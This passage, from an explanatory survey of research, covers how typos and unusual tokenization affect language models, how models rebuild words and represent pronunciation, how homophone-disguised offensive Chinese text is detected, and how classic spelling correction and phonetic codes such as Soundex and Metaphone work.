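In the rerun, the averages moved closer together and Comma lost its lead. Individual categories changed much more. On English spelling and grammar errors, the Gemma 2 model's drop went from 0.14 to zero and the Comma model's from 0.05 to 0.15. Gemma 2's new run used only 5 percent fewer tokens than the old one, so a slight change in training can evidently shift one category as much as a change of tokenizer can. The rerun left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, the two most interesting cases. ByT5's model was trained on less than a quarter as much text as Gemma 2's, and it might have done better with more.

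### Same letters, different tokens

Researchers can also bypass the tokenizer and give the model a split other than the canonical one, such as "c" and "at" for "cat". The text is still spelled correctly, so any loss of accuracy must come from the tokens.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with three instruction-tuned models and 20 benchmarks, mostly in English. They either picked a random split from all those finer than the canonical one or split the whole text into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

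| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of the models had trained on such splits. The best of them lost less than a tenth of its score even when every letter was a separate token, which breaks up text far more than a few typos do. OLMo 2 lost more than a third, but the abstract gives figures only for Qwen2.5. Losses generally grew as the pieces got smaller. The models did better when they wrote out an answer than when they picked a letter from a list. Zheng and colleagues suggest that writing helps because the models write in normal tokens, which then become part of the text they read.

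Splitting text in an unusual way improves accuracy on some tasks. When text was split into single characters, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent at counting letters and from 68.6 to 82.9 percent at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Its tokenizer normally groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

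Robustness to unusual splits depends on instruction tuning. When a question was split into single characters, the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 produced barely readable text with words like "haviin" and "gauests". They apparently still recognized the words in the question. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to repeat an oddly split word, the base version succeeded 90.8 percent of the time, almost as often as the instruction-tuned version, at 92.0 percent.

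Neither version could reliably tell an oddly split word from a misspelled one. When shown one of each and asked which was misspelled, the two versions chose correctly 48.2 and 55.8 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat the odd split as bad spelling. The base version is trained to continue a text in the same style, so it produces misspellings of its own, while the tuned version has learned to answer in fluent English however the question is written.

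To find out which part of instruction tuning matters, Zheng and colleagues also tuned a small Llama model in several ways. With the usual markers between question and answer, 79 percent of the words it wrote were common English words, compared with 7 percent without the markers.

If models cannot distinguish words split into unusual pieces from misspelled words, this may be because those pieces appeared in the training data mostly in misspellings. Training on enough typos from the web would also help to explain why unusual splits do so little harm.

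Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared how far odd splits and typos moved OLMo 2's internal state (the vector it has computed by the end of the prompt) from its usual position. Both displacements stabilized during pretraining in every layer except the last, where they grew. Success on oddly split programming problems rose gradually during pretraining and jumped with instruction tuning, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues. Success on normally split problems rose at the same points, so tolerance of odd splits seems to come with general ability rather than as a separate skill.

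They then gave the tuned OLMo 2 each HumanEval problem many times, with different random splits, with different typos, or with the prompt unaltered and some randomness in the model's answers. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. For any number of attempts, the model solved the most problems with unaltered prompts, fewer with typos, and the fewest with random splits.

The results support Jain and colleagues' conclusion that typos must affect the model in some way beyond moving the boundaries between tokens, since otherwise the two sets of results would be more alike. The results also suggest that broken tokens do more harm than wrong letters, but the comparison is uneven. The typos appeared only in the plain-language description of the task and changed at most one letter in each selected token, while random splitting could break a token into many pieces and made the prompts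 longer than the typos did.

### Splits in other languages

The tolerance that Zheng and colleagues found does not extend equally to other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar experiment in 27 languages with six tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The table gives the average relative drop in score.

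| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama 3.1 lost about twice as much here as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, although both the tasks and the languages differ. Larger models lost somewhat less. The version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters dropped 21.1 percent on mathematics and 14.6 percent on reading comprehension, while the version with 14 billion dropped 16.2 and 10.8 percent.

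Finer splits also turn a text into more tokens, and the extra length could itself lower accuracy. To rule this out, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test, on school science questions, with random splits that had almost as many tokens as the canonical ones. Accuracy hardly changed in English, going from 88.0 to 87.9 percent, and rose slightly in French. But it fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian and from 78.3 to 73.0 percent in Arabic.

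Unusual token boundaries do harm by themselves in many languages, but the number of tokens seems to matter at least as much. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that most of the gap remains when the number of tokens is held constant, but their figures do not quite support this. When splits had at most 5 percent more tokens than normal, the average loss over the 24 languages listed was 2.8 points, less than half of what any of the three models lost on the same questions with unrestricted random splits.

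Ghosh and Jyothi found that unusual splits did more harm in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many tokens. In TokSuite, tokens per word predicted nothing, but Altıntaş and colleagues made a different comparison: they varied the tokenizer and gave every model the same mix of languages. Ghosh and Jyothi compared languages within one model, and the languages that a tokenizer splits most are often those with the least training text. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of heavy splitting from the effect of having little training text.

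### How a model puts a word back together

To answer a question split into single letters, a language model has to work out what the words are. It passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. A mechanism called attention lets each position draw information from earlier ones, so the vector at the "s" of "g, a, s" can come to represent the whole word.

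Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for signs of this. They gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters and compared the vectors in each layer with the model's token embeddings. They counted a word's normal token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any position. The table gives the highest share of tokens recovered in any layer, with the range over four benchmarks, and the accuracy each model lost.

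| Model | Normal tokens recovered | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

Yang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the recovered words by removing them. At each letter of a word, they subtracted the part of the vector in the direction of the word's normal token. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onward, but hardly at all when they began in late layers, presumably because the model had already used the information. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in early layers reduced both the number of words recovered and the accuracy of the answers.

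The amount of recovery doesn't explain why some models lose more accuracy than others. Llama 3.2 recovered more words than Qwen2.5 but lost far more accuracy. Timing may be part of the reason, since Llama 3.2 recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest too late to affect its answers. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery was associated with robustness within a model family, but they could not attribute the differences between families to any single design feature.

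*From Tokens to Words*, mentioned earlier for its artificial typos, also found signs that models rebuild whole words from subword pieces. This ability must help with misspellings, but a misspelling makes the job harder. Joining the letters "d, o, c, t, r, o" doesn't produce "doctor", so the model must find a word that is merely similar. The tests by Yang and colleagues used correctly spelled text, so they don't show how often models manage this.

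### Do losses follow the disturbance of the tokens?

If broken tokens cause the loss, errors that disturb more tokens should do more harm. Tao and colleagues found that character errors disturb tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletions at equal rates of corruption. Part of this gap arises because text contains several times as many characters as words, so replacing 10 percent of the characters takes many more edits than deleting 10 percent of the words. Per edit, character errors disturb tokens only about two to three times as much as word deletions.

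Tao and colleagues then measured the harm to sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector so that a search engine, for example, can compare it with others. They tested how well the similarity between two sentences' vectors agreed with human ratings. Removing 10 percent of the words left all nine models with 87 to 89 percent of their score on clean sentences, while replacing 10 percent of the characters left them with 51 to 63 percent.

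The models also differed much more on character errors. The standard deviation across their curves was 14.2 percent of the mean for replaced characters and 2.2 percent for deleted words. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizers, which split a damaged word in different ways. Among models that share a tokenizer, the figure for replaced characters fell to 5.6 percent in one group and 8.6 percent in another. That fits their explanation, but the models within a group are also similar in other ways, which could explain the smaller differences. The first group, for instance, consists of MiniLM models, which share a design as well as a tokenizer.

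Another experiment kept the share of damaged characters constant but placed the damage in longer and longer runs. Damage to single characters produced 0.73 token edits per original token, while runs of twelve produced only 0.36. The spread between models also fell, from 14.3 to 5.6 percent. The result shows that models diverge more when errors are scattered. But longer runs also hit fewer words, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of broken tokens from that of damaged words.

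The most direct test compared CANINE, which reads characters, with three subword models: BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Tao and colleagues trained all four in the same way to produce sentence vectors. When they replaced 10 percent of the characters, CANINE kept 70 percent of its clean score, and the subword models kept 49 to 55 percent. All four did about equally well when words were deleted, so CANINE was not more robust to every kind of error.

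This is good evidence that character errors do more harm when a model reads subword tokens. The subword models lost 47 percent of their score on average, and CANINE lost 30 percent. If the whole difference were due to tokens, they would account for 17 of the 47 points, or a little over a third of the loss. That estimate is rough because it rests on a single character-level model, and CANINE also differs from the others in its original training and design. The noise was also heavy, since replacing 10 percent of characters damages about four in ten five-letter words.

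Tao and colleagues found that when a deleted word and a character error changed the same number of tokens, the deleted word moved the sentence's vector about three times as far. The number of changed tokens therefore can't be used to measure how much harm an error does. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence changes one token and reverses the meaning, while a typo in "restaurant" may change four and leave the meaning clear.

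The effect was much weaker in ordinary language models. Tao and colleagues measured how far errors shifted a model's predictions for the next token, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69. Replacing 10 percent of the characters shifted predictions by 0.30 on average, and deleting 10 percent of the words shifted them by 0.17. The character errors disturbed these models' tokens six to seven times as much as the word deletions did, but shifted their predictions less than twice as much. Across 18 models, the spread was 4.8 percent for character errors and 2.0 percent for deleted words. This gap is far smaller than the one among the embedding models, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

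### Broken tokens or wrong letters?

For English text and recent instruction-tuned models, wrong letters probably lower scores more than broken tokens do. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, splitting whole prompts into tokens at random lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 12.3 percent. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, wrong-key typos in only one word in ten broke far fewer tokens but lowered the model's score by 21.0 percent. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks were different and some of the typos changed the numbers in mathematics problems, which inflates the second figure.

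Results from models without subword tokens also suggest that most of the loss from typos remains when there are no subwords to break. On English noise, ByT5 lost 0.14, compared with an average of 0.15, so removing subwords reduced the loss by about a fifteenth. The CANINE comparison suggests a reduction of about a third. The ByT5 estimate may be too low because the model was trained on less text, and the CANINE estimate applies to sentence embeddings under heavy noise.

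These experiments may still underestimate the tokenizer's part, because an unusual split and a misspelling can make each other's effects worse. A model can recognize "doctor" from unusual pieces if the letters are right, and a person can recognize "doctro" because its letters are visible. A subword model that receives "do", "ct" and "ro" has to handle both the unusual pieces and the misspelling, and it has learned how those pieces are spelled only indirectly. Experiments that split correctly spelled words can't measure this combined effect. A better test would give one model the same misspelling split in several ways, to see whether "doctro" is easier to recognize as six letters than as three pieces, but none of the experiments described here did this.

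The tokenizer's share of the loss is probably larger outside English. Accuracy fell in Arabic and Hungarian when words were split in unusual ways, even when the number of tokens hardly changed, and ByT5's tokenizer had a clear advantage on Turkish text with wrong-key typos. The tokenizer's share is largest for decorative characters, where XGLM's tokenizer avoided most of the loss by converting them to plain letters first.

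## What do language models know about how words sound?

A reader can recognize "nite" as "night" by saying it aloud. A language model could do something similar internally, but only if it has learned how its tokens are pronounced. Most language models have never processed speech, so they have to infer pronunciation from clues in text, such as rhyming poems, pronunciation guides and the choice between "a" and "an". *PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) found that text-only models did notably well at converting English words to phonemes, counting syllables and finding rhymes. But a model can memorize that "night" rhymes with "kite", so researchers have also looked for information about pronunciation in the models' internal vectors.

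### What a probe can show

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some property of a word from a vector inside a language model. The language model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe only computes weighted sums. To predict whether a word with the vector *e* contains the phoneme *k*, it calculates

$$s_k = w_k \cdot e + b_k$$

and answers yes if the result is high enough. Training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$.

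Such a simple program cannot work out pronunciation through complex rules of its own, so if it succeeds on words it was not trained on, the vectors must contain information about pronunciation in an easily readable form.

A successful probe doesn't prove that a model knows how words sound. A probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training words, so researchers usually train a second one on random vectors for comparison. A probe may also rely on spelling, since one that detects the letter "m" will nearly always be right about the "m" sound. And the model may never use the information that the probe finds, so researchers change the vector and see whether the model's answers change.

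### The sounds of familiar tokens

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, probed the smallest Llama 3.2 model, which has about a billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on English words that have their own tokens, using each token's vector of 2,048 values to predict which of 44 phonemes the word contains. The probe got the phonemes right for about 96 percent of the words, compared with 42 percent for a probe trained on random vectors.

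The second probe's 42 percent is surprisingly high, because random vectors hold no information about pronunciation. It had probably memorized many of the words it was scored on. The first probe could have done the same, so the gap between the two scores is better evidence than the 96 percent. The probes also ignore the order of the phonemes, so "cat", "tack" and "act" all have the same correct answer. Random vectors hold no information about spelling either, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from letters rather than sounds.

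McLaughlin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They asked it for words that rhyme with a given word and changed that word's vector *E* to

$$E + c(\mu - \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the probe's set of weights for the word's own vowel, $\mu$ is the set for another vowel and *c* controls the strength of the change. With "leet" as the word, increasing *c* moved the model's suggestions from words with the vowel of "meet" to words with the vowel of "met". The directions are not perfectly clean. When they moved "store" slightly towards the vowel of "met", the model suggested words with the vowel of "meet".

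They also found an attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention) that seems to copy the sound of the target word to the place where the model writes its answer. In 100 trials checked by hand, the model found a rhyme only when this head's output favoured similar-sounding tokens. In 25 of those trials, the output favoured such tokens but the model still failed to find a rhyme.

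One way to separate sound from spelling is to use the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on a word's first sound rather than its first letter, as in "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, trained linear probes on about 9,000 tokens per model whose first letter matches their first sound, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested the probes only on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where relying on the first letter would always give the wrong answer. The probes were right on 41 of 41 exceptions for a Llama model, 39 of 41 for Qwen2.5 and 49 of 50 for Gemma 3.

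Kim and Lee also tested the models on invented words. They created 500 vectors that statistically resemble those of real tokens and varied each one only along the direction the probe had found. The models then had to translate a Chinese sentence into English with one of these invented tokens as the noun. Moving the token's vector along this direction shifted their choice from "a" to "an". Similar experiments worked for sound-dependent word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

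The models must have learned something more general than a list of words, but it may not be knowledge of sound. Kim and Lee labelled each token by the article that precedes it in Wikipedia, and a language model can learn from the same kind of text that "hour" tends to follow "an". The direction could therefore represent "follows *an*" rather than "starts with a vowel sound". Consistent with this reading, moving an invented noun's vector along the direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the models' answers when Kim and Lee asked them directly whether the noun begins with a vowel sound.

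### Splitting words and losing their sound

Tokenizers usually split misspelled words into several tokens, so it matters how well models represent the pronunciation of split words. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether two words rhyme, identify a word's phonemes and count its syllables, using vectors from different layers of six models.

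For the rhyming test, Liao and Shi used 200 pairs of words that rhyme and 200 that don't. They left out rhyming pairs with the same last three letters so that the probe could not rely on matching spellings. A pair like "night" and "kite" qualifies. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and probes trained on random vectors scored between 49 and 52 percent.

They then put slashes between the letters, turning "boy" into "b/o/y", which forces the tokenizer to give each letter its own token. The table shows the probe's percentage accuracy in each model's best layer.

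| Model | Normal tokens | Letters separated by slashes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.2 | 79.1 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 72.4 | 83.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 85.1 |

Separating letters with slashes made rhymes easier for the probe to detect in every model, especially the older ones. But it did not reliably improve the models' answers when Liao and Shi asked them directly whether two words rhyme, so the probe could detect information that the models did not use.

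Smaller pieces are not the only way to help. Liao and Shi suspected that tokens also hide pronunciation when they cut across syllables, and they devised a measure of this, the syllabification-tokenization alignment distance (STAD). A word with *n* + 1 letters has *n* places where a cut could fall. For each place *i*, let $b_i$ be 1 if the tokenizer cuts there and 0 if not, and let $c_i$ be the same for syllables. Then

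$$\text{STAD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|b_i-c_i|$$

"Musical" has the syllables "mu", "si" and "cal", but Llama 3's tokenizer splits it into "mus" and "ical". The syllable and token breaks disagree at three of the six places between letters, so the word's STAD is 0.5. "Doctor" as a single token has a STAD of 0.2, because it has no token break after "doc", one of its five places. The misspelling "doctro", split into "do", "ct" and "ro", has a STAD of 0.6 if its syllables are "doc" and "tro".

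Probes did better on words whose tokens matched their syllables exactly than on words with a STAD above 0.25. In Llama 3.1, the best scores for counting syllables were 0.94 for the first group and 0.79 for the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For identifying phonemes, they were 0.39 and 0.35.

The difference in syllable counting is largely a result of the test's design. When every token in a word is a syllable, counting tokens gives the right answer without any knowledge of sound. BERT's probe could do this even from the input layer, before the network had processed anything. It scored 0.999 there on words whose tokens match their syllables, probably because BERT adds each token's position to its vector in that layer.

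The phoneme scores avoid this problem but are hard to interpret. Liao and Shi numbered the phonemes and trained the probe to predict the numbers, so a wrong phoneme with a nearby number counted as nearly right. They chose this method to keep the probe simple and acknowledge that it does not suit the task well. Their evidence that syllable boundaries have an effect is therefore weaker than their evidence that separate letters do.

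Liao and Shi also propose a way to improve existing models without replacing the tokenizer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on 4,200 examples, most of them ordinary conversations, in which the answers gave the pronunciation of selected words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. The model improved at all three tasks, but its accuracy fell from 69.9 to 68.8 percent on GSM8K mathematics problems and from 65.3 to 64.4 percent on MMLU. The selected words came from a list of 10,000 common English words, and Liao and Shi did not test the model on misspellings.

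### Sounding out an unfamiliar spelling

If a model receives "nite" as the tokens "ni" and "te", information about how the token "night" sounds does not help it. The model would have to work out how the two pieces sound together and then find the real word that sounds the same. Adding up the sounds of the pieces is not enough, because English letters can change the sound of letters they are not next to. The final "e" in "nite" is silent but changes the vowel in "ni", which sounds different in "nickel".

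A direct test would give a model invented spellings that the tokenizer splits into pieces and ask which real words they sound like. The wrong answers would have to look as much like the invented spelling as the right one does, so that the model could not succeed by matching letters. None of the English experiments described here did this. Kim and Lee came closest, but each of their invented words was a single token whose vector they built themselves. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested five models on invented Italian words and found little sensitivity to the patterns inside words that guide human readers. That test concerned what the words seem to mean, so it is only indirect evidence about sound.

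Chinese has a closer equivalent. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) replaces every character in common four-character idioms with another that has the same pronunciation, including the tone. For example, 人杰地灵 (*rén jié dì líng*), which praises a place for its talented people, becomes 仁截帝聆. The new string makes no sense and is unlikely to appear in any training text, so a model can hardly have memorized the answer and has to find the idiom by sound.

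Yue and colleagues also tested the two halves of the task separately: writing the Pinyin of the altered idiom, and naming the original idiom from its Pinyin. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Altered idiom to Pinyin | Pinyin to original idiom | Altered idiom to original idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9 | 41.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.6 | 82.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.5 | 95.4 | 35.1 |
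| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 94.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 97.2 | 89.7 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 |

Three Chinese students solved nearly all of a sample of 100. GPT-4o was 99.6 percent accurate on one half of the task and 94.6 percent on the other, but it combined them correctly in only 62 percent of cases. Reliably going through the Pinyin should have raised that to about 94 percent. Reasoning closed much of the gap, and the reasoning examples that Yue and colleagues publish begin by writing out the Pinyin. The models had the necessary knowledge but did not reliably connect two spellings through their sound unless they wrote the sound down.

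This is more encouraging than the results for typos, where reasoning seemed to make GPT-5.4 less accurate. But Yue and colleagues told the models to look for a homophone, while a model that reads ordinary text must first notice that something is wrong. They also tested Chinese sentences in which a pun replaces an expected word, but the prompt still told GPT-4o that there was a pun to find. It found the pun in 97.6 percent of the sentences but recovered the expected word in only 71.2 percent.

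Chinese also leaves out the hardest part of the English problem. A character is a familiar unit with a known pronunciation, so the model never has to sound out fragments. Its knowledge also depends on how common the character is. GPT-4o gave the right Pinyin for all of the most common characters it was tested on, but for only 74.8 percent of the rarest group. (The students managed 46 percent of those.)

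### Adding Pinyin to the prompt

Models recover words from Pinyin more easily than from the wrong characters, so including the Pinyin in the prompt might help. Two research groups tried this on disguised abuse and reached opposite conclusions.

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) started with 4,582 Chinese sentences from social media, half of them offensive. A program replaced about 30 percent of the characters in each sentence with homophones from a dictionary. One of their examples of homophone replacement changes 太贱 ("so despicable") to 肽键 ("peptide bond"), which is also pronounced *tài jiàn*.

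Xiao and colleagues asked four models whether each sentence was offensive, giving them the text alone, the Pinyin alone or both. They used GPT-4o without further training. They first trained the other three, all small open models, with the same kinds of prompt on COLD, a collection of Chinese text labelled as offensive or harmless. The table shows the results with instructions in Chinese. Each score is a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences.

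| Model | Original text | Disguised text | Disguised text and Pinyin | Pinyin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.649 | 0.613 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.651 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.741 | 0.723 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that adding Pinyin reduced every model's performance, but in their own results GPT-4o's score on disguised text rose from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions and from 0.709 to 0.719 with English ones. The harm to the open models was small and depended on the language of the instructions. With English instructions, adding Pinyin changed their scores by at most 0.004.

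GPT-4o's improvement may be due to chance. Replacing a character with a homophone should leave the Pinyin unchanged, so a model that receives only Pinyin should score the same on original and disguised sentences. The open models did, but GPT-4o's two scores differed by 0.018 with Chinese instructions and by 0.029 with English ones, more than it gained from the added Pinyin.

In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real comments from the Chinese platform RedNote that replace words by sound. Half of them are offensive. One commenter calls somebody 沸物 ("boiling stuff"), which sounds like 废物 ("worthless trash"). Others use Latin letters or digits, such as 4 (*sì*) for "die" (*sǐ*). The harmless comments include jokes and typing errors, so a model cannot pass the test by treating every replacement as abuse.

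Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B the text either alone or with its toneless Pinyin. In some tests, they also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Neither model had any extra training. The F1 score here is for offensive comments only, so it is not comparable with the scores in *ToxiCloakCN*.

| Model | Prompt | Offensive comments found (of 250) | False alarms (of 250) | F1 |
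|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | text | 109 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o | text, step by step | 93 | 6 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o | text and Pinyin | 125 | 9 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | text | 131 | 37 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | text, step by step | 101 | 20 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | text and Pinyin | 145 | 39 | 0.668 |

With Pinyin, both models came close to the study's best score, 0.672, which OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached without Pinyin. But GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments, and the two models got only 13 and 12 more answers right out of 500. Guo and colleagues do not break down the Pinyin results by type of disguise, so it is unclear whether the gains came from replaced characters, the hardest type for the models, or from letters and digits.

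Step-by-step reasoning made both models worse. In one example, the comment literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o described the literal meaning, reported no homophones and classified the comment as harmless. In the idiom test, by contrast, the models' task was to find a homophone, and the strings had no competing literal meaning.

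### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-4o, the only model in both tests, improved with pinyin in both, though its score on disguised text rose less in *ToxiCloakCN*. The results conflict among the open models, where Qwen2.5 32B improved and the three smaller ones did slightly worse.

A likely reason is that Xiao and colleagues trained the open models on COLD, where a model can usually recognize abuse from the characters alone. Adding Pinyin to such examples lengthens the input but does little to train the model to rely on it. Even on the original sentences, Llama 3 scored lower with Pinyin (0.672) than without it (0.689) when given Chinese instructions. Model size may also matter, since the smaller models in *Phun-Bench* were worse at turning Pinyin back into words.

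Commenters on RedNote also disguise words differently from the program in *ToxiCloakCN*. They often choose a word that sounds close to the original but not identical, such as one with a different tone. Words that differ only in tone look identical in Pinyin without tone marks. The commenters tend to disguise the insult itself, while the program replaced any word in its dictionary, including harmless ones.

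Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so the explanations remain untested. A fair comparison would run the same models on both collections of text, with and without the extra training, and repeat each run several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

Adding Pinyin to a prompt can also lower a model's score on undisguised text. GPT-4o's score on the original sentences fell from 0.796 to 0.763 with Chinese instructions, but hardly changed with English ones. One syllable can stand for dozens of characters, so Pinyin may suggest insults that the writer never intended. Training a model on the links between spelling, sound and meaning may work better than adding Pinyin to its prompt. *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation* (2025) took this approach and reported the best results on *ToxiCloakCN* at the time.

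## How can the intended word be recovered before tokenization?

A program can correct misspellings before tokenization. Once it changes "doctro" to "doctor", the tokenizer produces the usual token, and the language model needs no extra training. Companies commonly handle misspellings this way, according to Sperduti and Moreo. However, the model receives only the corrected text, so it cannot undo a wrong correction.

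Most correctors work in two steps. They list words that the writer may have meant, and then they rank them.

### Ranking the candidates

Around 1990, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM began to treat misspellings as the output of a "noisy channel", something like a bad telephone line. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, explain the idea. The writer had a correct word *w* in mind, and errors on the way to the page distorted it into the string *x*. The corrector picks the word that most probably led to *x*:

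$$\hat{w}=\underset{w\in C}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;P(x\mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here *C* is the list of candidates, P(*w*) is the probability of the word itself, and P(*x* | *w*) is the probability that someone who means *w* will write *x*. The formula comes from Bayes' rule but omits the division by P(*x*), which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the ranking.

Jurafsky and Martin work through the misspelling "acress". They take P(*w*) from word counts in a collection of 404 million words, and P(*x* | *w*) from counts of real errors. For "actress", for example, P(*x* | *w*) is the number of times people wrote "c" for "ct", divided by the number of times "ct" occurs. "Acres" could become "acress" in two ways, since either "s" may be the extra one, so they add the two probabilities.

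| Candidate | Error | P(*x* \| *w*) | P(*w*) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | "e" for "o" | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | missing "t" | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres | extra "s" | 0.0000663 | 0.0000318 | 2.1 |
| access | "r" for "c" | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |
| caress | swapped letters | 0.00000164 | 0.0000017 | 0.0028 |
| cress | extra "a" | 0.00000144 | 0.000000544 | 0.00078 |

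"Across" narrowly has the highest score because it is a common word, but the intended word was "actress", as the phrase "versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" shows. The corrector therefore needs the probability of each word in its context. "Actress" and "across" are equally likely after "versatile", at 0.000021 each, but "whose" follows "actress" with a probability of 0.0010 and "across" with a probability of 0.000006. When these probabilities replace P(*w*), "actress" scores about 2,000 times as high as "across".

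The same formula can catch errors that happen to form another word, which Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates as putting at 25 to 40 percent of spelling errors. In "two of thew", a dictionary check misses the error because "thew" is a word (it means muscular strength). The corrector therefore has to include the typed word among the candidates. If writers get 95 percent of their words right, "thew" scores 0.95 × 0.0000000995, and "the" scores 0.000007 × 0.48, which is about 35 times as much. The result depends on the assumed error rate, and for a very careful typist the calculation could favour "thew".

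### Searching by sound

A corrector can only rank words that are on its list of candidates. Many correctors list the dictionary words within one or two edits of the misspelling, which works for most typing errors but can miss sound-based respellings ("nite" is three edits from "night"). Correctors can also search by phonetic code, a short string computed from a word's spelling that should be the same for words that sound alike.

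The oldest well-known code is Soundex, patented in 1918 and designed for surnames. The steps below follow MOGenWeb's *American Soundex*, and the digits are those in the coding guide of the US National Archives:

1. Keep the first letter.
2. Replace the other consonants with digits: b, f, p and v with 1; c, g, j, k, q, s, x and z with 2; d and t with 3; l with 4; m and n with 5; r with 6.
3. Where the same digit occurs twice in a row, keep one.
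4. Drop the remaining letters, which are the vowels and h, w and y.
5. Keep the first letter and three digits, adding zeros if there are too few.

"Republican" becomes R, e, 1, u, 1, 4, i, 2, a, 5 after the second step. The two 1s, for "p" and "b", have a "u" between them, so both stay. Dropping the vowels leaves R11425, and the last step shortens this to R114. In "republikan", the "k" gets the same digit as the "c", so the result is again R114. A search for words with that code therefore finds "republican". It also finds "republish", because the code ends before the two words differ.

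Soundex fails in both directions, as three pairs show:

| Pair | Codes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| phone, fone | P500, F500 | The first letter stays, although "ph" and "f" sound the same |
| night, nite | N230, N300 | The silent "g" counts as a consonant |
| yar, year | Y600, Y600 | Vowels do not count, so different words collide |

The collision matters in text that mixes Hindi and English, where "yar" is a common spelling of the Hindi word for "friend". First-letter errors may also be more common than people assume. Ingels (1996) cites a study of typed telephone conversations in which 18 percent of misspellings had one, though Ingels suspects this figure is unusually high.

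Metaphone, which Lawrence Philips published in 1990, applies its rules to groups of letters. It codes "ph" as F, so "phone" and "fone" both become FN. It also drops many silent letters, such as the "k" in "knight" and the "gh" before a "t", so "night", "nite" and "knight" all become NT. But it keeps a vowel only at the start of a word, so "yar" and "year" still get the same code, YR. Its rules are specific to English. A later version, Double Metaphone, gives some words a second code for an alternative pronunciation.

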